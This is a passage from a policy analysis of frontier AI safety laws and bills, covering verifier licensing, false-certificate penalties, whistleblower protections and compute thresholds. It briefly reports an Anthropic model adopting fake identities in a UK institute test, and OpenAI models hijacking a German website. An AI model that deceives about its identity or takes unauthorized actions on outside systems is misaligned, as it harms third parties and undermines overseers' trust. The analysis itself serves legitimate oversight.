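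The bill would give verifiers better access than annual auditors get. A developer could stop an auditor from taking notes or removing documents, but any restrictions on a verifier would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the findings first. But the July text doesn't provide for security clearances, so a verifier might have to judge a model's nuclear knowledge without knowing which answers were dangerous.

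Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for licensing competing verifiers that can improve their methods, and for allowing the government to revoke a license when a verifier's work fails in practice. Competition could also reward leniency, because the developer chooses its own verifier. Suppose a verifier has four clients that each pay $5 million a year, and an honest report would lose it one of them. A lenient report protects $5 million in annual revenue but puts all $20 million at risk if the government finds out. Over a single year, leniency pays if the chance of losing the license is below

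5 / 20 = 25%

Over several years, the threshold depends on how long the client would have stayed and how long the verifier would otherwise have kept its license. Since the bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits, the risk of losing their license is the main thing that keeps them honest. The government therefore needs enough skilled testers of its own to recognize a bad assessment.

The verifier also wouldn't have to approve a model before release. It would report at least every six months, and the government could order an extra assessment at any time, but a company that releases a model every two months could release three between regular reports. ARI, an advocacy group, objects that the bill lets developers decide whether to release dangerous models and that a market of verifiers would take years to set up. The bill's timetable supports the second objection, since the Commerce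 Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and assessments would not become compulsory until a year after it licensed a verifier with capacity to take on a client.

These details may change. On November 19, 2026, Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement of a summary of her updated bill, with the full text to follow.

### What government institutes do now

The US government's main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2026, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) put CAISI's appropriation at $15 million. That is less than a sixth of the computing cost of the cheapest model SB 1047 would have covered. A draft bill from Trahan and Obernolte would have authorized $100 million a year and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the usual federal salaries. Also in June, the House Science Committee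 advanced a separate Obernolte bill to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The White House has moved faster than Congress. Transformer reported that President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary evaluations of frontier models and early government access to them. In October, the White House introduced a Super Intelligence Force led by the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Having an intelligence official in charge could help with the problem of classified information. Hashim and colleagues report that the force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. They also write that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before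 a release, would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

The December deadline could bring in outside auditors a year before SB 1047's date. But developers will choose auditors quickly from a small field, with no federal license to show which ones are competent or independent.

The UK AI Security Institute tests models that companies have agreed to share. It has been especially good at finding jailbreaks. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) mentions an institute report in which an Anthropic model took on several fake identities. The institute's record suggests that a government team can find problems that a company's usual testers miss. A finding from the institute is not a British certificate, and an American regulator would need the company or the institute to share the evidence before relying on it.

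### The sanctions for a false statement

Early versions of SB 1047 would have applied perjury law to the certificate, which puts the person who signs at risk, not just the company. Under California's penal code, stating without qualification something you do not know to be true is equivalent to stating something you know to be false. An executive would therefore be safer signing a statement that begins "our tests give us 95% confidence that" than one that begins "our model cannot". A separate federal law makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency, punishable in most cases by up to five years in prison. It would cover a certificate filed with the Commerce Department even if the bill that created the certificate did not mention perjury.

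SB 53 imposes civil penalties for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Statements made in good faith are exempt only if they were also reasonable, so an executive's sincere statement would not be exempt if the executive had ignored an alarming test result.

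For a developer's public report on a model, the July text of the FRONTIER Act has almost the same exception, but it prohibits only false statements that the developer makes "knowingly". A company that knows a statement is false can hardly have made it in good faith, so the exception adds very little. The word "knowingly" also removes the penalty for honest carelessness in that report. The bill does not use the word in its proposed penalties for false information in the ownership and contact statement that large developers file, or for material misrepresentations or omissions in the report that a very large developer sends the government after each outside assessment.

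| The developer's statement in its public report on a model | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A deliberate lie | Violation | Violation |
| A sincere claim based on careless testing | Violation | Probably no violation |
| A sincere claim based on careful testing that proves wrong | No violation | No violation |

California's rule is better for a certificate because careless testing is probably more common than lying. A company that can be penalized only for lying has less reason to look for evidence against its own claim.

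Securities law can also apply, since developers raise money from investors. Investors can sue for their losses if a company knowingly or recklessly misleads them about something important to them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can seek penalties. Presenting the certificate as an opinion may not protect the company. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a company's share registration documents can mislead if it omits important facts about how the company reached it. Suppose a developer told investors that it judged its model unable to help with chemical weapons but did not mention that only three chemists had tested it. The developer might be liable even if it believed the judgment. Any damages would go to investors who lost money, not to people hurt in an attack.

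### Whether the penalties would deter anyone

The June 2024 version of SB 1047 capped the civil penalty at 10% of the cost of developing the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, excluding labor. For a model that cost $100 million, the first penalty could be no more than $10 million. If there is a 50% chance that the state detects the violation and collects the full amount, the expected penalty is

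0.5 × $10 million = $5 million

More generally, let *d* be the chance of paying, *r* the penalty rate, *C* the development cost without labor and *G* the gain from signing falsely. The penalty deters a company that cares only about money if

d × r × C > G

If the chance of being penalized is 50% and the penalty is 10% of the model's development cost, the expected penalty is 5% of that cost, and it deters false certification only when the company would gain less than that. A model that earns back its development cost in profits over one year earns about 2% of that cost each week, so launching three weeks early is worth more than the expected penalty. If the model has to earn the same amount in two months because a successor will replace it, launching about three days early is worth as much as the expected penalty. Proper testing takes much longer than three days, so a dishonest company would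 profit by skipping it.

The same $100 million model gives these results under the other rules:

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Expected at even odds | Expected at one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first violation | $10 million | $5 million | $1 million |
| SB 1047, later violation | $30 million | $15 million | $3 million |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.1 million |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026), false report left up for 60 days | $60 million | $30 million | $6 million |

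The bill allows up to $1 million a day for a continuing violation, and the last row assumes a court would count each day the report stayed online. SB 53's maximum penalty, which legislators cut from $10 million, is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the law counts as large.

A false claim that a model cannot enable these weapons probably has a less than even chance of being discovered. It comes to light only if someone repeats the tests, an employee talks or an attacker uses the model. Companies can also keep embarrassing events quiet for a while. Irwin cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's models hijacked a German website in May 2026 and that company officials knew about it for weeks before the public found out in September.

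The calculation leaves out reputation, which matters a great deal to a company that sells to banks and hospitals. It also assumes that executives care only about money. Many clearly don't want to help anyone build a weapon and would test carefully without any penalty. But penalties are meant for companies that would otherwise test carelessly, and SB 1047's first fine was too small to deter them.

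Larger fines would deter false certificates only up to the amount a developer can pay. If a false certificate adds $5 billion in expected harm and the chance of detection is 50%, the fine would have to be $10 billion to make the company bear the full cost. Many developers could not pay that, and a company that expects to go bankrupt after a disaster has little reason to fear a larger fine.

### Court orders and personal liability

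An injunction can take away the sales that made a false certificate worthwhile. Suppose the $100 million model would earn $100 million over its life, and there is a 50% chance that a court will stop it halfway through. The expected loss is

0.5 × $50 million = $25 million

This is five times the expected fine. The June version of SB 1047 let the Attorney General ask a court for a full shutdown or the deletion of the model's weights, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If investigators had found a false certificate before anyone was hurt, and couldn't show that a threat was imminent, the developer would probably have faced only the fine. A better rule would let a court suspend sales until the developer produced an accurate certificate.

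The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have a similar limit because they require an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days in most cases, and a final one 90 days unless the government renewed it. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could face up to ten years in prison. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction to enforce the bill's reporting rules without showing imminent danger. An injunction could force a company to correct a false report, though probably not to withdraw the model.

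Personal liability can deter an executive from signing a false certificate even when a corporate fine would not. The company can absorb a $10 million fine as a business expense, but the executive would serve any prison sentence personally and receives only part of the gain from an early launch. Executives may protect themselves by avoiding bad news, since a person who never saw an alarming result did not knowingly lie about it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, addresses this in financial reporting by making chief executives certify that they have set up controls to bring important information to them. An AI certificate should require the same and record any objections from the people who ran the tests.

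The June version of SB 1047 also let a court hold related companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably, or if their structure would prevent the state from collecting. Without such a rule, a developer could avoid paying by putting a risky model in a subsidiary with no money.

### Whistleblowers

An employee who knows that a certificate omits a bad result can raise the chance of detection at lower cost than many inspectors could. If good whistleblower protection raised that chance from 10% to 50%, the expected penalty would increase fivefold with the same fine.

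The June version of SB 1047 prohibited developers from preventing employees from reporting suspected violations to the Attorney General, or retaliating against those who did. SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report either a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law's disclosure rules. The second ground is more useful against a false certificate, because an employee who knows that a test result is missing may not know whether the model is dangerous. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give the person who made the report monthly updates.

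Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections. That was a mistake, because contractors do much of the testing of models and rating of their answers, and may notice problems that permanent staff miss. The June 2026 draft of the federal bill protected employees and contractors, according to DLA Piper, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act has no section on whistleblowers.

Legal protection can't remove all the risk of speaking up. Hashim and Irwin report that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and that one of them believed the reason was putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Whatever the reason in that case, an employee with a similar worry might keep quiet. A financial reward could help, and US law already offers one to people who expose false claims for government money.

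### What aid groups certify about terrorism

Before it closed in 2025, USAID, the US foreign aid agency, required many grant recipients to certify that, to the best of their current knowledge, they had not given material support to terrorists in the previous ten years, and that they would take reasonable steps to avoid doing so. Like a certificate of non-facilitation, this was a signed denial of having helped others cause harm, and recipients needed it to get a benefit.

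The Justice Department enforced these certificates through the False Claims Act, which penalizes people who knowingly make false claims for federal money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth and deliberate ignorance, so an organization can't protect itself by refusing to check whether its certificate is true. The government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each claim. A private person can also sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

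In 2017, the American University of Beirut agreed to pay $700,000 to settle such a case with the US Attorney's office in Manhattan. The university had let representatives of two media outlets linked to Hezbollah attend journalism workshops, among other things. The next year, Norwegian People's Aid settled with the same office for about $2 million. The case concerned mine clearance in Iran and a democracy project for young people in Gaza, neither of which the United States had funded. The charity said it had thought the certificate covered only work that USAID paid for. An outside advocacy group had started the case.

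The government did not have to show that the workshops or the youth project had contributed to an attack. An AI law should not require proof of harm either, because the point of checking a certificate is to find errors before anyone uses the model to cause harm. The Norwegian case also shows why a certificate has to state its scope clearly. An AI developer might make a similar mistake if its certificate did not specify whether it covered internal versions of the model or copies modified by customers.

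The word "material" means different things in US terrorism law and AI certification. Terrorism law defines material support by listing kinds of help, such as money, training and expert advice, so even a small amount can count. If an AI law used this definition, hardly any general-purpose model could qualify for certification.

An aid group also certifies facts about its own past, so it can check its records and compare its partners' names with government lists of terrorist organizations. A developer has to predict what strangers could do with its model, and it has no comparable list to check. The False Claims Act also generally requires a claim for government money or an attempt to avoid paying money owed to the government, so it would not cover a developer that used a false certificate only to escape safety duties. The act could apply if a federal agency bought the model under a contract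 that required the certificate. Congress could therefore get much of the act's force by requiring the certificate in government contracts.

### The "conflict free" label

Under a 2012 SEC rule, many companies listed in the United States have to investigate whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbors. Congress wanted to cut off money to armed groups that controlled mines. The rule originally required some companies to describe their products as not having been "found to be 'DRC conflict free'". For the first two years, or four for smaller companies, they could describe them instead as "undeterminable".

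Many companies needed that option. The US Government Accountability Office found that most companies reporting in 2014 could not determine where their minerals came from, and none could tell whether the minerals had financed or benefited armed groups. An AI certificate should have a similar option for a developer that doesn't know whether its model could help with a weapon. Without it, the developer would have to either certify more than it knows or admit to a danger it has not established.

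The National Association of Manufacturers sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held in 2014, and again on rehearing in 2015, that the compulsory label violated the First Amendment. The majority called the label "a metaphor that conveys moral responsibility for the Congo war". Companies still had to investigate and file reports, but the government could not make them condemn their own products with that label.

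A law that made developers label their models "not found safe from weapons use" could face the same challenge. SB 1047 was less exposed because it called for a filing to a regulator rather than a public label, and because from April 2024 developers could choose whether to seek the exemption. A requirement to report specific test results would also be easier to defend than a compulsory label, although companies might still challenge it.

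After the 2014 decision, SEC staff announced that companies didn't have to use any of the labels, but would need an independent audit if they chose to call their products "conflict free". AI regulators could use the same rule. A developer that wanted credit for claiming its model can't enable weapons of mass destruction would have to let an assessor check the claim. Developers that didn't make the claim would follow the ordinary safety duties. This would also reserve the small number of qualified assessors for the certificates that matter most.

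The minerals rule also shows how quickly enforcement can weaken. In 2017, SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that left the detailed investigation of their suppliers out of their reports. The rule was not repealed, but companies risked much less by ignoring its most demanding part.

A metal already has an origin, so a manufacturer can ask its suppliers about it and use invoices to trace it to a smelter, even if this is hard. A developer's assessor has to judge tests and forecasts, because the certificate concerns attacks that nobody has planned yet. If the certificate proves false, the developer can't recall an open-weight model, whereas a manufacturer can drop a bad supplier and correct its next annual report.

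## How certification compares with other ways to comply

Most AI laws and bills don't require a developer to certify that its model can't help with a weapon of mass destruction. They let the developer publish a safety plan and follow it, sign a code of practice, wait for a regulator's approval, or release the model and pay for any harm. Many also exempt developers whose models used less than a set amount of computing power in training.

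These routes differ most when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, which is common. Under SB 1047, a developer that couldn't reasonably exclude the danger would have received no exemption and would have had to follow a safety protocol. If a regulator has to approve each release, a model whose danger is uncertain stays off the market. Under a published framework, the developer can usually release the model. Strict liability also allows the release, but the developer must pay for any harm the model causes.

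| Route | What the developer must show | Who decides | Burden of proof | Main cost | Legal effect | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of inability | The model can't materially help | The developer, subject to challenge | The developer at signing, the state afterwards | Testing | Lifts most duties | Weak tests pass for proof |
| Published framework | It has a plan and follows it | The developer | The state | Reporting, plus audits in Illinois | Makes the plan binding | The plan promises too little |
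| EU Code of Practice | The risk is acceptable under its own criteria | The developer, supervised by the European Commission | Mostly the developer | Tests, reports and outside evaluators | Offers an accepted way to meet the AI Act's duties | The criteria are lenient |
| Approval before release | The model meets the regulator's standard | The government, sometimes relying on licensed assessors | The developer | Delay | Permits release | Applications pile up |
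| Strict liability | Nothing before release | A court, after harm | The victim, on causation | Damages or insurance | Makes even a careful developer pay | The harm exceeds what the developer can pay |
| Liability shield | It published a protocol and a report | A court, after harm | Probably the victim, on recklessness | Paperwork | Blocks claims over the largest harms | A careless developer pays nothing |
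| Computing threshold | It used too few operations to be covered | The developer | The state | Almost nothing | Removes the duties altogether | A small model is dangerous |

### Published safety frameworks

California, New York and Illinois all rely on published frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one core template. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 while complaining that it was not specific enough, and legislators then rewrote it to align with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

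The framework requirement applies to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53, as reproduced by the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, lists ten topics that the framework must address, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow from them, the use of outside assessors and the protection of unreleased weights. The company decides how to address each topic. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card.

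| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

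The Illinois column follows *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), which describes the act as the governor signed it on July 6. It also reports that New York's law applies only above $100 million in computing costs and uses a threshold of 100 victims. But the amended text from the New York State Senate has no cost test and uses California's threshold of more than 50 people.

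None of these laws requires anyone to show that a model is safe. To collect penalties, the state has to prove that the company broke its own plan, failed to file something or made a misleading statement, and only the attorney general can sue. This gives companies more reason to draft their frameworks carefully than to test their models carefully. If a framework promised filters on every route to a dangerous model, a gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms would be a violation. If it promised only "appropriate safeguards", the state would have to argue about what was appropriate, which gives companies a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

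The laws limit this a little. A developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can't weaken a promise in secret. In Illinois, an auditor will also report whether the developer has substantially complied, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But if a developer complies fully with a weak framework, the auditor still has to report that it complied.

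In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups argued that companies can't be trusted to set their own safety rules, and that the government should set binding standards and require independent audits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees signs of consensus around published frameworks.

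AEI's argument was stronger when regulators knew little about how companies tested for weapons risks. Developers have since disclosed much of this information in system cards, including for models they treat as able to help novices. Requiring developers to describe that danger is useful, but the company that earns money from the release still decides how much danger to accept.

### The EU Code of Practice

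The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how. Signing the code is voluntary. Providers that sign can rely on it to show that they meet the Act's duties, and others have to show this some other way.

The Act as adopted in 2024 lets the Commission fine these providers from August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is $300 million, which is 300 times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

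The code goes further than the state laws because it requires the developer to conclude whether its model's risk is acceptable. CBRN weapons are one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The signatory sets its criteria for an acceptable risk in advance, tests the model against them, and may not release a model that fails. It then sends a report with its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. This is close to a signed safety case, though the signatory still writes its own criteria and doesn't need the office's approval to release the model.

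A signatory gets lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged safe. It can do without independent outside evaluators for the risk in question. If the comparison holds for every risk, it can also skip the updated report that the code otherwise requires every six months for its most capable models. To qualify, the developer has to meet three conditions:

1. It does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
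2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
3. It knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would increase the risk.

The developer must also know well how the reference model works, so in practice it usually compares the new model with one of its own. SB 1047's shortcut for weaker models required neither this knowledge nor benchmarks tied to the particular danger. The virology model that could have passed California's comparison would probably fail the EU's, because a biology benchmark would detect its capabilities.

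The third condition has a weakness, since a developer that investigates less will know of fewer differences, and it no longer has to hire the outside evaluators who might find the rest. Random checks on a small share of these comparisons would fix much of this problem. Despite this weakness, the EU's rule is a better model for a certificate than SB 1047's because it avoids repeated testing without treating a low general ranking as evidence about weapons risk.

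### Approval before release

A regulator could also make the decision itself. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a scheme modeled on how the US approves drugs and aircraft, for use with the largest AI projects. Developers would need permission before large-scale training and again before release, and monitoring would continue afterwards. Salvador acknowledges that the regulator would have to specify when a model is ready for release and find a way to filter out safe models before they enter the process. A certificate of inability could serve as that filter.

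Two proposals from late 2026 would bring something similar into federal law. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released and would have licensed verification organizations do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies, as Hashim and colleagues describe. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous release. The evaluators would also test models before internal use, which matters because staff and contractors can get dangerous help long before the public can.

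According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger rules. A developer might therefore need federal clearance and still have to publish the frameworks that state law requires. Most of the act's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately.

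Senate negotiators have considered a different arrangement, according to a September Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft, whose text has not been published, would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders opposed such an override.

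The power to approve a model and the power to block one have opposite effects when the government does nothing. If the regulator has no staff to review a model, the developer cannot release it under a rule that requires approval, but can under a rule that only lets the regulator block it. A blocking rule also puts the burden of proof on the government, which has to find a reason to block the model, and a developer with a good legal team can contest that reason. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) says that one such proposal, a leaked federal draft from Anthropic, would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today.

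Requiring approval delays releases, and the harm depends on whether the regulator can keep up. Suppose a company finishes a model every 60 days and each review takes 45. If the company works on the next model during the review, it still releases one every 60 days, each 45 days late. The delay hurts a company whose foreign rivals don't wait, but it doesn't reduce the number of models released.

A queue is much worse. If five companies each submit six models a year and the regulator can review 12, the backlog after one year is

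30 − 12 = 18 models

The newest application would then wait another year and a half. If 20 of the 30 models were similar enough to earlier ones to qualify for lighter treatment, the other ten would fit within the regulator's capacity. An approval system therefore needs some exemption, and the quality of the evidence for that exemption again matters.

Approval also raises the questions that make certification difficult. The regulator would still have to decide how much uplift is too much, which baseline to use and whether eight failed attempts are enough. It has no profit at stake in the answers, which is a real advantage. But it would use many of the same tests, and for a model like Mythos 5.1 it would face the same disagreement among a handful of experts.

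### The export-control directive of June 2026

The US government can restrict a model without any new AI law. In June 2026, it issued an export-control directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched that month. Anthropic's system card had placed the underlying model below the threshold for help with novel weapons, and the public version had filters that blocked almost all biology queries, but neither prevented the order. Customers later regained access.

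A formal certificate would probably have made no difference. It lifts only the duties named in the law that creates it, and a state law can't exempt anyone from federal export controls. Export rules also differ in that they govern who may receive a technology. Even if a model is harmless in the hands of the American public, the government may not want a foreign military to have it.

The developer would have little recourse in court either. The main export-control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of agency actions. A developer could still raise constitutional claims, but it couldn't simply ask a judge to compare the government's evidence with its own test results. The Senate's September draft would at least let a developer challenge a decision to block its model.

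Congress could make a federal certificate more useful without giving up emergency powers. It could require an agency that restricts a certified model to identify, in a classified document if necessary, which claim it disputes or what new information it has. The developer would then know what further evidence to collect, and the agency would have to confirm, change or lift the restriction within a fixed time. Without such a rule, outsiders can infer little about a model's safety when a restriction ends, because the agency may have lifted it for diplomatic or commercial reasons.

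### Strict liability

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH model bill uses strict liability, which makes a developer pay for certain harms even if it was careful. The developer needs no permission and files no certificate. It must decide how much testing is worth paying for, and it has a reason to look for dangers regulators haven't thought of. This approach is attractive when the regulator knows less than the developer.

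The approach works poorly for weapons of mass destruction. A victim has to show that the model contributed to the attack, which may be impossible if the attacker is dead, used several models or ran an open-weight copy at home. The damages can also exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a model creates a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an attack that does $50 billion in damage, a court would trace the attack to the model 30% of the time, and the developer has $5 billion:

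expected harm = 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million

expected payment = 0.001 × 0.3 × $5 billion = $1.5 million

The developer would bear 3% of the harm it expects to cause. A law could raise that share by requiring insurance, but the insurer would want evidence before setting a price. The developer would then need something much like a certificate, and the insurer would have to judge it with no history of AI-assisted attacks to learn from.

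The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable, but for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would clearly cover a model that breaks into a hospital's computers on its own, but it might not cover a model that explains a laboratory step to someone who then builds a weapon, because the person took the harmful action. Legislators who want liability to deter this kind of help should cover it explicitly.

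### The Illinois liability shield

Illinois considered the opposite policy a few months before it enacted its audit law. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms". These harms kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion in property damage, including through a CBRN weapon that the model "materially enabled". A developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed a safety protocol, and had published a report on the model at release.

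This would have excused ordinary carelessness. A developer could run poor biology tests, describe them accurately, and owe nothing to the victims unless its conduct was reckless. The thresholds also produce a strange result, because families could sue a careless developer under ordinary law if its model helped someone kill 99 people, but not if it helped someone kill 100.

The bill offered several shortcuts to compliance. A developer with a similar safety protocol would count as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the EU code's requirements. It would also qualify if it had an agreement that let a federal agency study its models, supported evaluations of risks such as biological ones, and allowed the government to release information about the results for public models. The agreement didn't have to let the agency stop a release, and the agency didn't have to conclude that the model was safe.

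A developer that used the federal route would have had to file a certification with the Illinois Attorney General, attesting only that a suitable agreement existed. The certification could have been true even if the model gave good instructions for growing a virus. The bill made a false certification a violation but, as introduced, set no penalty for it.

There are two reasonable arguments for some protection from liability: a company that faces unlimited damages may hold back a useful model, and protection gives it a reason to publish its methods. But SB 3444 also accepted compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework, and California had required one since January 2026, a month before Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill. Large developers would have received immunity largely for work they already had to do.

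OpenAI supported the bill but later backed away from it, while Anthropic opposed it. On May 22, the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee, the last action recorded in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026). A fairer version would have kept developers liable for careless testing and given them credit in court for following a demanding standard written by someone else.

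### Exemption by computing power

The computing threshold is the most successful alternative to certification. A model below it is legally presumed harmless, so its developer doesn't have to argue that it is. The amount of computing used is also much easier to establish than a model's abilities. A company can estimate it before training, and an outsider can check it against the chips used and how long they ran. California's Department of Technology must consider both of these advantages when it reviews the threshold each year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department can only recommend changes, which legislators would have to enact.

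The laws in California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one that used more than 10^26 operations. This threshold works only if models below it are reasonably safe. On December 4, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, were below the threshold, which seriously weakened that assumption.

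The comparison is fair only if Anthropic and the laws count the same things.

| Law or bill | Threshold | What counts toward it |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10^26 operations | The original training run, plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
| SB 3444 | More than 10^26 operations, or computing costs above $100 million | Training, with no mention of fine-tuning |
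| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | All computing meant to improve the model before release, including the generation of synthetic training data |

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, makes up a growing share of training, so a count that leaves it out could miss a lot of computing. Anthropic seems to have included it. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification on Twitter that the company's figure covers training after the first stage. If so, Anthropic counts computing in roughly the same way as the state laws.

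Synthetic data could still affect whether a company is exempt. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10^25 operations for initial training, 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10^25 to generate training examples with an older model. Under the state laws, the total is probably 9 × 10^25, just below the threshold, because they don't mention the compute used to produce data. The EU's method counts that compute, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26. A company near the threshold could therefore shift compute from training to data generation and stay exempt in all three states.

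SB 3444's cost test causes a different problem. The cost and operations thresholds in its definition are equivalent only when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. As computing gets cheaper, the cost test covers fewer models, and the operations test mostly determines which models are covered.

Outsiders can't tell from Kaplan's disclosure which models fall below the threshold. In a reply to backslashN, another commenter guessed that the Mythos and Fable models exceed it, that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably don't, and that Opus 5 possibly doesn't either. If the guess about Opus 5 is right, it is not a frontier model under any of the three state laws, even though Anthropic treats it as having CB-1 capabilities and considers it dangerous without safeguards.

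If Opus 5 is below the line, Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above it, but it would not have to publish a risk assessment for Opus 5, because that duty applies only to new frontier models. SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so its ban on false statements about that risk might not cover a false claim about Opus 5. California's whistleblower section defines catastrophic risk more broadly, to include risks from any foundation model, so an employee could report a danger that the company had no duty to disclose.

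Lowering the threshold would help for a while. If developers become three times as efficient each year, a level of ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years:

10^26 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

Even the EU's threshold would then barely cover it. A lower threshold would also cover many harmless models, unless the law had a good way to exempt them.

AI companies have also discussed using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies use it to help set limits on how fast they advance. Kaplan finds it useful for forecasting a model's strength but points out that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. It would also be a poor test of whether a model could help someone build weapons, since a model can predict ordinary text very well but have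 little knowledge of virology.

A better system would use computing power to decide who must do the expensive tests and a cheap biology test to catch dangerous models below the line. Suppose developers release 200 general models a year, ten of them above the threshold, and six are dangerous, three above and three below. A full assessment costs $1 million and a basic knowledge test costs $20,000. If 20 of the smaller models do well enough on the basic test to need a full assessment, the options compare as follows:

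| Rule | Yearly cost | Dangerous models assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Full assessment above the threshold only | $10 million | 3 of 6 |
| Full assessment of every model | $200 million | 6 of 6 |
| Full assessment above the threshold, basic test below it | $33.8 million | 6 of 6, if the basic test flags all three |

The basic test would in effect be a small certificate of inability for models that fail easy questions.

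### A small laboratory

A company with 30 employees that trains customer-service models with 10^24 operations each would fall below every threshold in the table, and it should. Writing a framework on catastrophic risk or waiting months for approval could cost more than the model earns. The computing exemption fits this company best, with the basic biology test as a condition. The company could run the test in a few days and sign a short statement of the result.

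The small company might instead adapt a large open-weight model that another company trained. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model with the required computing power. On the natural reading, light fine-tuning doesn't make the small company a frontier developer, even though the original training run was enormous. The same test would still apply, but this time the model probably wouldn't qualify. The company would have to rely on safeguards or ask for the original developer's evidence.

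The strongest objection to the exemption is the one Newsom raised against SB 1047, that a small specialized model might be just as dangerous as a large one. The basic test partly addresses this, because such a model would score well and lose the exemption. But a state can't check whether a laboratory ran the test if it doesn't know the laboratory exists. Cloud companies could help by telling customers who rent large amounts of computing power about the rule.

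### A frontier company with a closed model

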